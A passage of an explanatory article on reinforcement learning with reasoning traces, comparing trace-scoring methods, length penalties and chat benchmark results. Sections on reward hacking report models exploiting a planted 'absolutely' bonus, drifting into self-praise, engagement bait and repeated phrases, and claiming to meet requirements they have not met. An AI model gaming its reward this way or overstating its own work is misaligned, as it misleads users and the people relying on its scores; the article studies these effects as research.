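Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the reward model is not well calibrated for traces, and that the model learns to think better when only the answer is scored. They tested one model and one way of scoring the trace. Because the reward model gave a single score to the trace and answer together, a good answer after a clumsy trace could score lower than a weaker answer after a neat one. The drop in performance may come from this combined scoring as well as from the reward model's limited exposure to traces.

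### What NAVER and DeepSeek do

According to *HyperCLOVA X THINK*, NAVER Cloud's preference reward model also scores only the response, not the reasoning trace, so that the language model can develop its reasoning freely.

Other rewards in NAVER's training do affect the trace, but they depend on simple properties that a program can measure, not on a judgment about whether the reasoning is good. One is the share of characters in the same language as the prompt, which encourages the model to reason in that language. In a separate stage, the prompt sets a limit of between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens for thinking, and the reward includes a penalty for length.

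According to *DeepSeek-R1*, in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek scored only the final answer for helpfulness, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. For harmlessness, it scored the whole output, including the reasoning trace. This distinction makes sense if people can read the trace, because dangerous instructions there could still do harm, while a mistaken step doesn't necessarily make the answer less helpful. However, scoring the trace during training can make it a less reliable record of what led to the answer.

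### The case for scoring the trace

A reward for the answer alone can reinforce bad reasoning, such as the false claim about pesto. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make this argument about RLVR in *From &lt;&lt;Answer&gt;&gt; to &lt;&lt;Think&gt;&gt;*, and add that one reward per output gives the model little information. They also argue that process reward models don't generalise well and need a different way of dividing the trace into steps for each type of task. They instead score the reasoning as a whole on three separate dimensions.

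*R2-Write*, from researchers at Alibaba, addresses a different problem, which is that models lack useful reasoning habits when they write. In a pilot study, the researchers compared three reasoning models with counterparts that answer directly. WritingBench and HelloBench test writing, and the other two benchmarks test mathematics. Each cell gives the score without reasoning, then with it.

| Models | WritingBench | HelloBench | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
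|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.2 → 79.1 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 → 71.8 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 → R1-0528 | 78.8 → 79.0 | 77.4 → 78.0 | 92.2 → 98.8 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

In relative terms, reasoning raised the writing scores by 0.3% to 1.2% and the MATH-500 scores by 7% to 11%. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the mathematics scores count correct answers and the writing scores are ratings from a judge model. The Qwen3-8B row compares one model with its reasoning switched on and off, while the other two rows compare separately trained models. Still, reasoning raised the mathematics score by a larger percentage than the writing score in all three rows.

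To look for a cause, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort passages from the traces into five types: checking a result, backtracking after an error, setting subgoals, working backwards from the goal, and summarising progress. In mathematics, checking and backtracking often helped the models reach the right answer. In writing tasks, the models mostly set subgoals, such as planning one section after another, and did very little checking or backtracking.

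This doesn't prove that more checking would improve the writing, since there may be less to check in a story than in an equation. *R2-Write* argues that much of what makes writing good or bad can still be checked. Questions of taste have no right answer, but a judge model can detect a missing requirement, a wrong citation, a factual error or a repeated paragraph.

### Writing examples of revision

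The first part of *R2-Write* is a way to produce traces that contain such checks, using a writer model and a judge model.

1. The writer thinks about the request and produces a draft.
2. The judge scores the draft against two rubrics, one for that particular request and one for general quality, and explains what is wrong.
3. The writer turns this criticism into a passage of reflection that identifies the problem and proposes a specific change. The prompt tells it to present every discovery as its own and suggests openings such as "Wait, I notice that".
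4. The writer revises the draft, and the judge scores the new version.
5. If the score has risen, the software keeps the reflection. The process stops when the draft reaches a target score or after three rounds.

The software joins the initial thoughts, the first draft and the successful reflections into one trace, and uses the final draft as the answer. A model trained on these examples learns to criticise and revise its own draft without a judge.

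One request was for a plan to celebrate a shopping centre's anniversary. In the trace, the model finds that a light show from noon to 8 p.m. overlaps with a celebrity event from 2 to 4 p.m. in the same plaza, and moves the show to the evening. The model could easily miss this conflict if it only planned one section after another.

The researchers chose requests on which Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers fell furthest behind a reference answer. They used 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning and another 5,000 for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning had the following effect on Qwen3-8B.

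| Training examples | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.84 |
| *R2-Write* answers without traces | 76.70 |
| Traces and answers from a larger Qwen3 reasoning model | 78.82 |
| *R2-Write* traces and answers | 80.71 |

The better answers account for slightly more than half of the improvement, and the traces account for another four points. All of the improvement came from imitation, before any reward for the trace.

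### Scoring each reflection

A model that has learned to reflect may reflect when it doesn't need to, or identify a problem and then fail to fix it. The reinforcement learning stage in *R2-Write* therefore rewards the reflections as well as the answer.

A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, first compares the answer with a high-quality reference answer. The answer reward Rₐ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The researchers chose comparison because it worked better than rating answers one at a time. Without the special examples, PPO raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score to 78.42 with comparisons and 73.42 with ratings.

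The judge then finds the passages in the trace where the model identifies a problem and proposes a solution. It asks three questions about each one:

- Is the problem real and worth fixing?
- Does the proposed change fit the rubric?
- Does the final answer carry out the change?

A reflection gets +1 if all three answers are yes and −1 otherwise. The process reward Rₚ is the average over all the reflections, and the total is

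R = 0.25 · Rₐ + 0.75 · Rₚ if Rₐ > 0, and R = 0 if Rₐ = 0.

Suppose a trace for the meal plan contains two reflections. In the first, the model notices nuts in Thursday's pesto and replaces the pesto with chilli. The final menu includes the chilli, so this reflection gets +1. In the second, the model notices that the total is $64 and proposes a cheaper dinner for Friday, but the final menu still lists the salmon. This reflection fails the third question and gets −1, so Rₚ is 0. If the judge still prefers this menu to the reference, the total reward is 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0 = 0.25. If the menu had also included the cheaper dinner, the reward would have been 1.

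| Reflections that pass | Answer wins | Answer ties | Answer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Neither | −0.50 | −0.625 | 0 |

Because of the condition on Rₐ, reflections earn no reward when the answer loses, so the model can't raise its reward by writing impressive reflections before a poor answer.

Because the reflections are weighted so heavily, a winning answer with two failed reflections earns −0.5, while a losing answer earns 0. Training can therefore push the model away from an answer that the judge prefers. If the weights were reversed, a winning answer would always earn at least 0.5 and a tied one at least 0.125.

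The process reward nevertheless helped. Reinforcement learning with the answer reward alone raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score from 80.71 to 82.22, and adding the process reward raised it to 83.80, about doubling the gain. On DeepResearchGym, a test of research reports, the quality rating rose from 7.46 to 7.80. On DiscoX, a translation test, accuracy rose by 0.34 points, but the ratings for fluency and appropriateness fell by less than 0.1.

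Traces also became about 20% shorter than with the answer reward alone. The researchers attribute this to fewer redundant reflections. The model may also have become more cautious, because every failed reflection lowers the average.

On WritingBench, a score based on the same three questions rose from 0.660 to 0.805, which mostly confirms that training increased what it rewarded. The higher writing scores are better evidence, though they also come from judge models. Three human experts reviewed the judges' evaluations of 100 answers and agreed with about 90% of them, but the experts did not grade the answers independently, and they did not check the reflections. A gain of 1.6 points is therefore encouraging but modest, especially since scoring only the answer had already worked well.

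### Scoring the structure of a trace

A developer can also define good reasoning in general terms and train a reward model to recognise it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, do this for mathematics and science. They assess efficiency and effectiveness at two levels, which gives four criteria:

| | Efficiency | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
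| Whole trace | No needless branches or repeated checks | A coherent line of reasoning that addresses the problem |
| Single step | No repetition or padding | Valid, consistent and justified |

Long traces are hard to compare directly, so Zhang and colleagues first convert each one into a graph. Software divides the trace into steps, and a language model links each step to the earlier steps it continues. If the trace tries two methods and then combines their results, the graph splits into two branches that later merge. The software then groups unbroken chains of steps into larger units.

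DeepSeek-V3.2 judges pairs of traces for the same problem. It assesses their structure from short summaries of the units, and their steps from the full text of the main path to the final answer. It gives a verdict on each of the four criteria, then an overall preference. Zhang and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and kept only pairs with consistent verdicts.

They also used only traces that ended in a correct answer. Otherwise, the judge might have preferred a trace because its answer was right, and a program can already check that. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 103,000 of these pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

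The reward model agreed with 88.6% of the verdicts on pairs outside its training data. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with only 78.6% when it compared the original traces without graphs, mainly because it declared many ties. These figures show that the reward model learned the criteria, but not that the criteria are right, since the same procedure produced both the training verdicts and the ones used to test it.

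A test on competition problems is more convincing. Qwen3-8B solved 44.7% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each, and 64.0% when the reward model picked the best of 16 traces. The reward model had never learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so traces that meet the criteria seem more likely to lead to correct answers.

For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues combine the trace score t with a check of the answer:

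R = c · (0.8 + 0.2 · sigmoid(t)), where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

A correct answer gets a reward of about 0.82 if its trace scores −2 and about 0.98 if its trace scores 2. An incorrect answer always gets 0. As in *R2-Write*, a good trace adds nothing unless the answer is good enough, but here a poor trace can never lower a correct answer's reward below that of an incorrect one.

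The trace score also lets GRPO learn from groups in which every answer is correct, by favouring the solutions with better reasoning.

The table shows average accuracy with each reward, first on five science and general reasoning benchmarks, then on five mathematics benchmarks. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues used ReasonFlux, an existing process reward model, in the same formula.

| Starting model | Check only | Check and ReasonFlux | Check and new trace score |
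|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3 / 32.5 | 17.5 / 33.3 | 19.4 / 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9 / 44.0 | 30.1 / 44.5 | 31.1 / 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9 / 20.4 | 29.8 / 23.2 | 31.8 / 24.2 |

The new trace score raised every average by 2.0 to 3.9 points over the check alone, and training the 7B model took only about 11% more computing time. ReasonFlux also helped, but less, so some of the improvement may come from having any reasonable way to rank correct outputs. The new score's lead of 1.0 to 2.4 points over ReasonFlux is better evidence that the four criteria themselves help.

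### Why the results differ

These gains are compatible with the loss that Bhaskar and colleagues found, because the experiments scored traces in different ways. In the RLMT test, a general preference model trained on finished answers gave one score to the trace and answer together. The judge in *R2-Write* evaluates each reflection using specific questions. Some are fairly easy to answer, such as whether the model carried out a change, which the judge can check by comparing the reflection with the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained their reward model on traces. The last two methods also score the answer separately and reward a trace only if the answer is good enough.

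No experiment shows which of these differences matters most. The studies also used different models, tasks and algorithms, and Zhang and colleagues worked only with problems that have checkable answers. For a developer using an ordinary preference reward model, scoring only the answer remains the better-supported choice.

A gated trace score in RLMT would need a threshold for a good enough answer. Zero wouldn't work, because preference scores are only relative. A developer could instead compare each answer with a reference answer, as *R2-Write* does, or require it to score above its group's average.

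With that gate in place, two more runs could help explain the RLMT result. One would score the traces separately with the original preference model, and the other would score them separately with a model trained to judge traces. If the first run did as well as answer-only training, the loss probably came from mixing the two scores. If only the second did, it is more likely that the original preference model cannot judge traces.

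## What changes during training: planning habits, length and reward hacking

RLMT leaves the reasoning trace unscored, so a developer has to read traces to find out how training has changed them. The reward curve is little help, because it rises both when the answers improve and when the model exploits the reward model. Saving outputs for the same held-out prompts every 10 or 20 steps works better, and lets the developer track the lengths of traces and answers separately and look for phrases that recur across prompts.

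### How the plans change

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the traces of their best model, the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before and after GRPO. Both versions had been through the warm start, so the comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to analyze the traces for the 1,024 prompts in WildBench.

1. It read each trace and listed three to eight traits of the planning, ignoring the topic.
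2. It compared the two models' lists for 20 prompts at a time and named the differences that recurred.
3. It condensed the differences from ten random batches into one list of traits.
4. For each trait and each prompt, it decided which trace showed the trait more strongly, or declared a tie.

Before GRPO, the model often planned from the top down. It laid out sections and subsections, then used a checklist to guide the plan. After GRPO, it first listed the constraints and subtopics, grouped related ideas into themes, and then planned the details. It also went back to revise earlier parts of the plan, which it had rarely done before. For a request to write a thread of tweets, the trained model noted what the user had asked for, planned the order of the tweets, checked the plan and wrote down refinements before it answered.

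For the family meal plan, a trace of the first kind might start with five headings, Monday to Friday, and fill them in one by one. A trace of the second kind would start with the nut allergy, the $60 limit and the half hour on Thursday, and might then group dinners that share ingredients before assigning each a day. The second kind also contains some of the checking that *R2-Write* found missing when reasoning models write.

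GPT-4.1-mini both proposed and judged the traits using the same prompts, so its verdicts are not an independent test. If the traces also became longer, that alone could make almost any trait more likely to appear.

A trait that becomes more common during training may not be what improves the answers. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge code, notes that several earlier works found no causal relation between a model's written reasoning and its final answer. The direct version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes no plans, also improved a lot during GRPO, so better planning can't explain the whole gain. The effect of planning could be tested more directly by deleting the list of constraints from a trace, having the model write its answer from what remains, and seeing whether the score falls.

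### Whether traces grow or shrink

In RLMT's zero run with Llama-3.1-8B, both the traces and the answers became longer during training. In TPO, the thoughts became shorter. *Thinking LLMs* reports their average length in characters after each round.

| Round | Generic prompt | Specific prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 815 | 2,125 |
| 1 | 605 | 1,560 |
| 2 | 467 | 1,430 |
| 3 | 346 | 1,320 |
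| 4 | 314 | 1,494 |

The thoughts became 61% shorter with the generic prompt and 30% shorter with the specific one, although with the specific prompt they grew again in the last round. In both methods the judge received only the answer, so neither method directly rewarded long or short reasoning.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) proves that rewards which ignore length lead to overthinking. In its model, a trace needs a certain number of useful steps to reach the right answer, and extra steps neither help nor reduce the reward. If a trace has ten steps but needs only six, 40% of it is redundant, yet it earns the full reward. This explains why padding can survive training, but not why TPO's thoughts became shorter even though its reward didn't penalize padding either.

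The policy gradient favours traces whose answers score well, so traces should grow if longer ones tend to lead to higher-scoring answers and shrink if shorter ones do. Before training, a developer can estimate how trace length will change at first by sampling several outputs per prompt and checking whether the longer traces lead to higher scores.

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained instruct models with 3 billion parameters. The reward was the log-probability that the model gave to a reference answer after its own reasoning trace. On mathematical proofs, the Llama model's traces shrank from 474 tokens to 9, of which about 5 were formatting. Before training, longer traces had tended to come with lower log-probabilities, so the reward would push the model towards shorter ones.

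That can't be the full explanation, because the same relationship held for mathematics problems with short answers, where the traces shrank at first and then recovered. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short traces kept the traces from collapsing in length, but the models then performed worse.

A similar pattern appears in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), where a model learned to propose research ideas that had to work when executed. Its traces quickly became shorter while the ideas stayed about the same length. Ideas that followed long traces failed more often, perhaps because they were more complicated. The model ended up proposing a few easily implemented ideas, so shorter traces can also be a sign of less varied outputs.

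The starting point may therefore explain part of the difference between TPO and RLMT. TPO began with an instruct model whose answers got worse when it was prompted to think, so shorter thoughts may have hurt them less. The base model in the zero run scored about equally badly with and without a plan, so there was less to gain from shortening the plan. The specific TPO prompt also required a draft and an evaluation, which left a lot of text to condense.

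TPO's length penalty may also have contributed, since RLMT had none. But the penalty applies to answers, so it would shorten thoughts only if longer thoughts tend to come with longer answers. That link is uncertain, because before training the specific prompt produced longer thoughts than the generic one but shorter answers. Both explanations are conjecture until someone trains the same model with and without the penalty, from each starting point.

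Longer thoughts are not always better. Wu and colleagues describe a TPO model that had to write one line of Python listing the primes up to 200. Its first draft was correct, but in its final response the model repeatedly gave a wrong version, called it a terrible idea and started again.

### How much reasoning the finished model needs

Bhaskar and colleagues also varied the length of the reasoning traces after training, using the warm-started reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B. Without intervention, the model wrote about 260 tokens of reasoning per prompt. In one test, they ended the trace after 127 tokens, even if the reasoning was unfinished. In another, whenever the model stopped before 513 tokens, they added a sentence telling it to re-analyse the plan and write a better response.

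| Reasoning tokens | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHardV2 | Chat average | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 128 | 23.5 | 44.9 | 13.1 | 27.2 | 73.3 |
| About 260 | 38.1 | 52.3 | 15.9 | 35.4 | 80.9 |
| Over 512 | 42.7 | 52.6 | 17.2 | 37.5 | 82.7 |

Cutting the trace short lowered the chat score by 8.2 points and left the model below its direct counterpart, which averaged 32.1. The model clearly depends on its plan, but it had never learned to work from one that breaks off midway, so the test doesn't show that 127 tokens are too few for a model trained to plan briefly. TPO's results suggest that a plan this short can be enough. With the generic prompt, its thoughts ended up 314 characters long, or roughly 80 tokens, and the model still scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval than the one trained to answer directly.

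Roughly doubling the length of the reasoning added 2.1 points, mostly from WildBench. The extra sentence asked for a better response as well as more text, so the gain may come from the instruction to revise rather than the extra length. Asking only for more text would separate the two. Factual recall on PopQA stayed within 0.2 points at all three lengths, which makes sense because a longer plan can't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

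### A planted flaw

Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether reasoning makes a model more prone to reward hacking by deliberately building a flaw into the reward. They repeated the GRPO runs on both warm-started versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation of the reward model's scores, to every answer containing the word "absolutely". The table shows the share of outputs that contained the word.

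| Training step | Direct model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The word spreads so fast and then levels off because GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's mean. If one answer in a group of eight contains the word, the bonus raises the mean by 0.85, so that answer's advantage rises by 5.96 and the other seven advantages fall by 0.85. Once seven answers contain it, the bonus raises each of their advantages by only 0.85 and lowers the remaining answer's by 5.96. When all eight contain it, the bonus cancels out. The light KL penalty barely slows the spread.

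The reasoning model exploited the flaw about 30 steps earlier than the direct model, and luck in finding the word doesn't easily explain the difference. At the starting rates, the word would appear in about 5 of the 64 groups in a step for the reasoning model and about 14 for the direct model, so the direct model had more opportunities to learn. The reasoning model may have exploited the flaw earlier because a decision in the trace, such as planning an enthusiastic opening, affects the whole answer at once. Reading the traces from steps 40 to 70 could test this.

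There was only one run with reasoning and one without. Reward hacking was far worse with reasoning at step 70 but no different by step 100, so a developer's conclusion about the effect of reasoning would depend on which step they checked.

### Habits that nobody planted

Real reward models have unintended flaws. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. Bhaskar and colleagues looked for four habits of this kind in their ordinary GRPO runs on Llama-3.1-8B, using the prompts from AlpacaEval and WildBench. The table shows how these habits changed between the warm start and the end of training.

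| Feature of the answer | Direct model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +166 words | +170 words |
| Bullet points per answer | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Answers ending with engagement bait | +17.6 percentage points | +23.2 percentage points |
| Answers that praise themselves | +11.4 percentage points | +21.7 percentage points |

Engagement bait here means a closing line such as an offer to describe ways of doing something. Self-praise means calling the answer comprehensive or thorough. Both models' answers grew by almost the same amount, so extra length doesn't explain why the reasoning model scores higher. The reasoning model added fewer bullet points than the other model, but its self-praise increased almost twice as much.

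These habits are not always faults. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and some users welcome an offer of more help. Self-praise is harder to defend, because it gives the user no information and may influence a judge. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme version in creative writing, where models add long explanations of how well they have met the user's requirements, even when they haven't. A developer can test whether a reward model encourages self-praise by deleting it from a sample of answers and scoring them again.

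### When a habit takes over

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tracked such habits over longer runs with a newer and larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained the model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling patients and writing short stories. Each step used 512 outputs, as in RLMT, and a preference reward model scored only the final response.

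On both the counselling and story tasks, the reward model's score kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. The counselling benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the story benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. RLMT runs last only 120 steps, so they may have stopped before a similar decline.

The outputs also became much more uniform. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect that most of them do. Developers have to compare outputs across prompts to notice the repetition.

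Repeated patterns also spread to the reasoning traces, which the reward model never saw. The story prompts came from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, and the share of traces that named the forum rose from 1% to 59%. GRPO applies the same advantage to the trace and the answer, so a phrase in the trace can spread because it helps produce a high-scoring answer or merely because it often appears alongside one. An analysis like the one with GPT-4.1-mini might have listed naming the forum as a planning trait that training had strengthened, which is another reason not to treat every new trait as an improvement.

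### Penalising length

TPO subtracts ρ times an answer's normalised length from its score to keep answers from growing longer during training. Without this deduction, answers from the model trained to respond directly became about 15% longer after a single round. With ρ at 0.5, the 200-word meal plan C beat the 800-word plan D, although D had the higher score before the deduction. The two plans tie at a ρ of about 0.44, so D would still win at 0.3.

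Wu and colleagues chose the smallest length penalty ρ for which the chosen outputs were, on average, no longer than the rejected ones. This kept answers at roughly the same length, though the penalty had to be stronger with the pairwise judge than with ArmoRM.

Because the lengths are normalised, TPO can penalise a small difference in length as heavily as a large one. If plan C had 498 words, plan D 502 and the other two plans 500 each, the normalised lengths of C and D would be −1.41 and +1.41, the same as with 200 and 800 words. With ρ at 0.5, TPO would then rank C, the weaker plan, above D because it is four words shorter.

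Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, object to subtracting a length penalty at all, because a model can then raise its reward by writing very little, however bad the answer. In their own experiments, this kind of penalty led to rapid shortening and much lower task rewards at every strength they tried. They instead divide the reward R by

1 + α · (length / average length in the group).

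Suppose a good answer has a reward of 0.9 and is 1.6 times the average length, while a poor one has a reward of 0.2 and is a fifth of the average length. Subtracting 0.6 times the relative length from the reward gives −0.06 for the good answer and 0.08 for the poor one, so the poor one scores higher. Dividing the reward by 1 + α times the relative length, with α also at 0.6, gives 0.46 for the good answer and 0.18 for the poor one. The poor answer would score higher only if α were above 5.

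On the 2024 AIME, a model trained with this method scored 44.0 with about 8,800 tokens per solution, compared with 41.0 and 12,900 tokens for ordinary GRPO. The method also limited length in a run with a learned reward, where answers grew moderately at first and then got shorter.

RLMT couldn't use the formula on raw preference scores, because they can be negative. If both answers scored −2, the long one would get −1.02 and the short one −1.79, so the formula would reward length. A developer would first have to convert the scores to a positive scale, for example with a sigmoid.

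### Penalising habits as they appear

A length penalty doesn't address habits like "Okay" or "galactic", so Baldo and colleagues let the list of penalties grow during training. Every five steps, a large language model checks 32 recent outputs and their scores for undesirable habits that training is about to reinforce, and it can add one penalty to the list. A smaller model checks every new output against the list, and the reward is the preference score minus 0.5 for each habit it finds. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled outputs trigger it.

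For example, a counselling reply that scores 2.0 but opens with "Okay" and ends by offering the patient two options would lose one point if both habits were on the list, and would then rank below a plainer reply that scores 1.4.

| Task | Reward | Benchmark, peak | Benchmark, step 200 | Reward model score, late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Preference score only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
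| | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Preference score only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The runs with penalties ended with lower reward model scores and higher benchmark scores. Part of the counselling gain was to be expected, because one of the benchmark's five ratings measures whether replies sound natural and free of repeated phrases, and that rating improved the most. But the other four also improved, including clinical accuracy. The method can only react to a habit that has already appeared, and checking every output takes extra computing time.

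Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 comparisons in which the preferred reply had none of the habits they had found, and retrained it. Its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained the counselling model with it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing, and most of the habits that emerged were new.

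## Results against standard RLHF

Standard RLHF also raises chat scores, so a high score after RLMT doesn't prove that the reasoning helped. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Bhaskar and colleagues trained two versions of every model with the same prompts, reward model, algorithm and settings. One version reasons before answering, while the other, the direct version, writes only the answer. In the warm start, the direct version learns from the same Gemini answers with the plans removed. In the zero runs, its prefix has no instruction to plan.

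Four of the nine benchmarks, including all three for chat, use another language model as the judge.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 1,024 requests from real users | A judge with a rubric for each request compares the answer with GPT-4's and gives −100, −50, 0, 50 or 100 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 user requests | GPT-4o compares the answer with GPT-4's; the score is the win rate, adjusted for length |
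| ArenaHardV2 | 500 difficult requests | GPT-4.1 judges the answers, with an adjustment for style |
| Creative Writing v3 | 96 story chapters | GPT-4.1 gives a mark out of 100 |
| PopQA | About 14,000 factual questions, some on obscure subjects | Share correct |
| MMLU-Redux | 5,700 questions in 57 subjects | Share correct |
| IFBench | 294 prompts with precise constraints | Average rate of compliance |
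| MATH-500 | 500 mathematics problems | Share correct |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 logic puzzles | Share solved |

The chat average is the mean of the first three scores. On AlpacaEval 2, a five-point lead means winning about 40 more of the 805 comparisons. WildBench scores each answer in steps of 50, so a model gains five points if one answer in ten moves up a step.

### Chat scores after GRPO

The table gives chat averages before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO.

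| Starting model | Before: direct | Before: reasoning | Lead | After: direct | After: reasoning | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 11.5 | 4.4 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 18.8 | 6.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 19.4 | 0.9 | 35.8 | 44.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.1 | 4.0 | 31.8 | 39.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, zero | −28.4 | −28.7 | −0.3 | 9.8 | 15.6 | 5.8 |
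| Qwen2.5-7B, zero | −19.8 | −20.8 | −1.0 | 23.5 | 29.0 | 5.5 |

After GRPO, the reasoning model scored higher than its direct counterpart in all six pairs. It also scored higher in 17 of the 18 comparisons on single benchmarks. The exception was ArenaHardV2 for warm-started Llama-3.1-8B, where the reasoning model scored 15.9 and the direct model 16.3. But most of the improvement came from preference training itself. GRPO raised the warm-started direct models by 15 to 25 points, and their reasoning counterparts finished 3 to 8 points above them.

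WildBench has extra weight in the chat average because its scale is twice as wide as the others. Rescaling it to 0–100 reduces the six leads to about 2.5 to 7 points.

Bhaskar and colleagues also ran WildBench with reference answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4. On this harder version, the warm-started reasoning models led their standard RLHF counterparts by 7 to 13 points, but all of them scored below zero, meaning the judge still tended to prefer Gemini's answers. The best, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored −15.8. An earlier version of Gemini had written the warm-start examples.

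### DPO and PPO

The reasoning models also did better with the other two algorithms, with one tie.

| Starting model | DPO, direct | DPO, reasoning | PPO, direct | PPO, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.1 | 30.1 | 37.4 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.3 | 26.9 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, zero | −24.0 | −21.1 | 7.3 | 13.4 |
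| Qwen2.5-7B, zero | 0.9 | 3.7 | −22.0 | −19.4 |

In the tied pair, the reasoning model did better on AlpacaEval 2 and worse on the other two chat benchmarks. It scored 81.9 in creative writing, compared with 71.3 for the other model.

The direct version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored higher with PPO (37.4) than with GRPO (35.8). If the reasoning and direct versions each use their better algorithm, the lead from reasoning is 6.6 points instead of 8.2.

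With all three algorithms, the lead grew during reinforcement learning for the warm-started instruct models but not for the warm-started base models. GRPO and PPO used a lower learning rate for the instruct models, but DPO used the same rate for all, so the learning rate can't fully explain the difference. The instruct models may have had more to learn about using a plan, because their earlier training had taught them to answer directly. TPO's slow start with an instruct model is consistent with this.

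The zero runs show that reinforcement learning can give a base model a lead too. The warm-started base models may already have learned from the teacher's plans much of what they could have learned from reinforcement learning.

The 36 combinations of starting model, algorithm and version come from about 40 training runs, so each score essentially rests on a single run. A lead of two or three points in one pair could be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the agreement across 17 of 18 pairs, although the pairs are not fully independent because they share prompts, a reward model and several starting models.

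### TPO's results

*Thinking LLMs* used a similar design a year earlier. Its direct model was trained with the same judge, instructions and loss as the TPO model, but without the thought prompt. The TPO model scored 52.5 on AlpacaEval and 37.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 48.4 and 33.0 for the direct model.

These figures compare each model's best round. On AlpacaEval, the TPO model led by 7.3 points after three rounds but by only 2.4 after four, because the direct model was still improving while the TPO model had started to decline.

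The result on Arena-Hard also depended on the setup. TPO beat the direct model on AlpacaEval in all four tested combinations of judge, instructions and thought prompt, but on Arena-Hard in only two. With Self-Taught Evaluator as the training judge, TPO's Arena-Hard score fell from 30.6 after two rounds to 24.3 after four, while the direct model reached 33.2.

To find out which requests benefit, the researchers sorted new instructions into 20 categories of 200 each and had GPT-4 compare the two models' answers. TPO did well in some categories not usually associated with reasoning, including health and marketing. However, the ranking of the categories changed a lot with the judge and the thought prompt, so the evidence for any particular non-reasoning subject is weak. Mathematics, reasoning, and language and translation were among the few categories that improved consistently.

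### RLMT against TPO

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with TPO. The table adds their DPO and GRPO runs from the same starting points.

| Method | New samples | Chat average, warm start | Chat average, zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, direct | Once | 19.3 | −24.0 |
| DPO, reasoning | Once | 21.7 | −21.1 |
| TPO, reasoning | Every round | 27.0 | −4.6 |
| GRPO, direct | Every step | 32.1 | 9.8 |
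| GRPO, reasoning | Every step | 35.4 | 15.6 |

RLMT with GRPO beat TPO by 8.4 points after a warm start and by 20.2 points without one. Methods that drew new samples more often scored higher. The methods also differ in other ways, such as TPO's length penalty and DPO's use of only two outputs per prompt, so how often they sample may not explain all of the difference.

Even the direct GRPO model did better than the TPO model that reasons. A developer who still trains on old samples could therefore gain more from switching to online reinforcement learning than from adding a reasoning trace. The zero setting, where the gap is large, is a harsh test of TPO, which was designed for models that already follow instructions.

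### Where reasoning did not help

Results outside the chat benchmarks are mixed. Each cell shows the score of the direct GRPO model, followed by that of its reasoning counterpart, both after a warm start.

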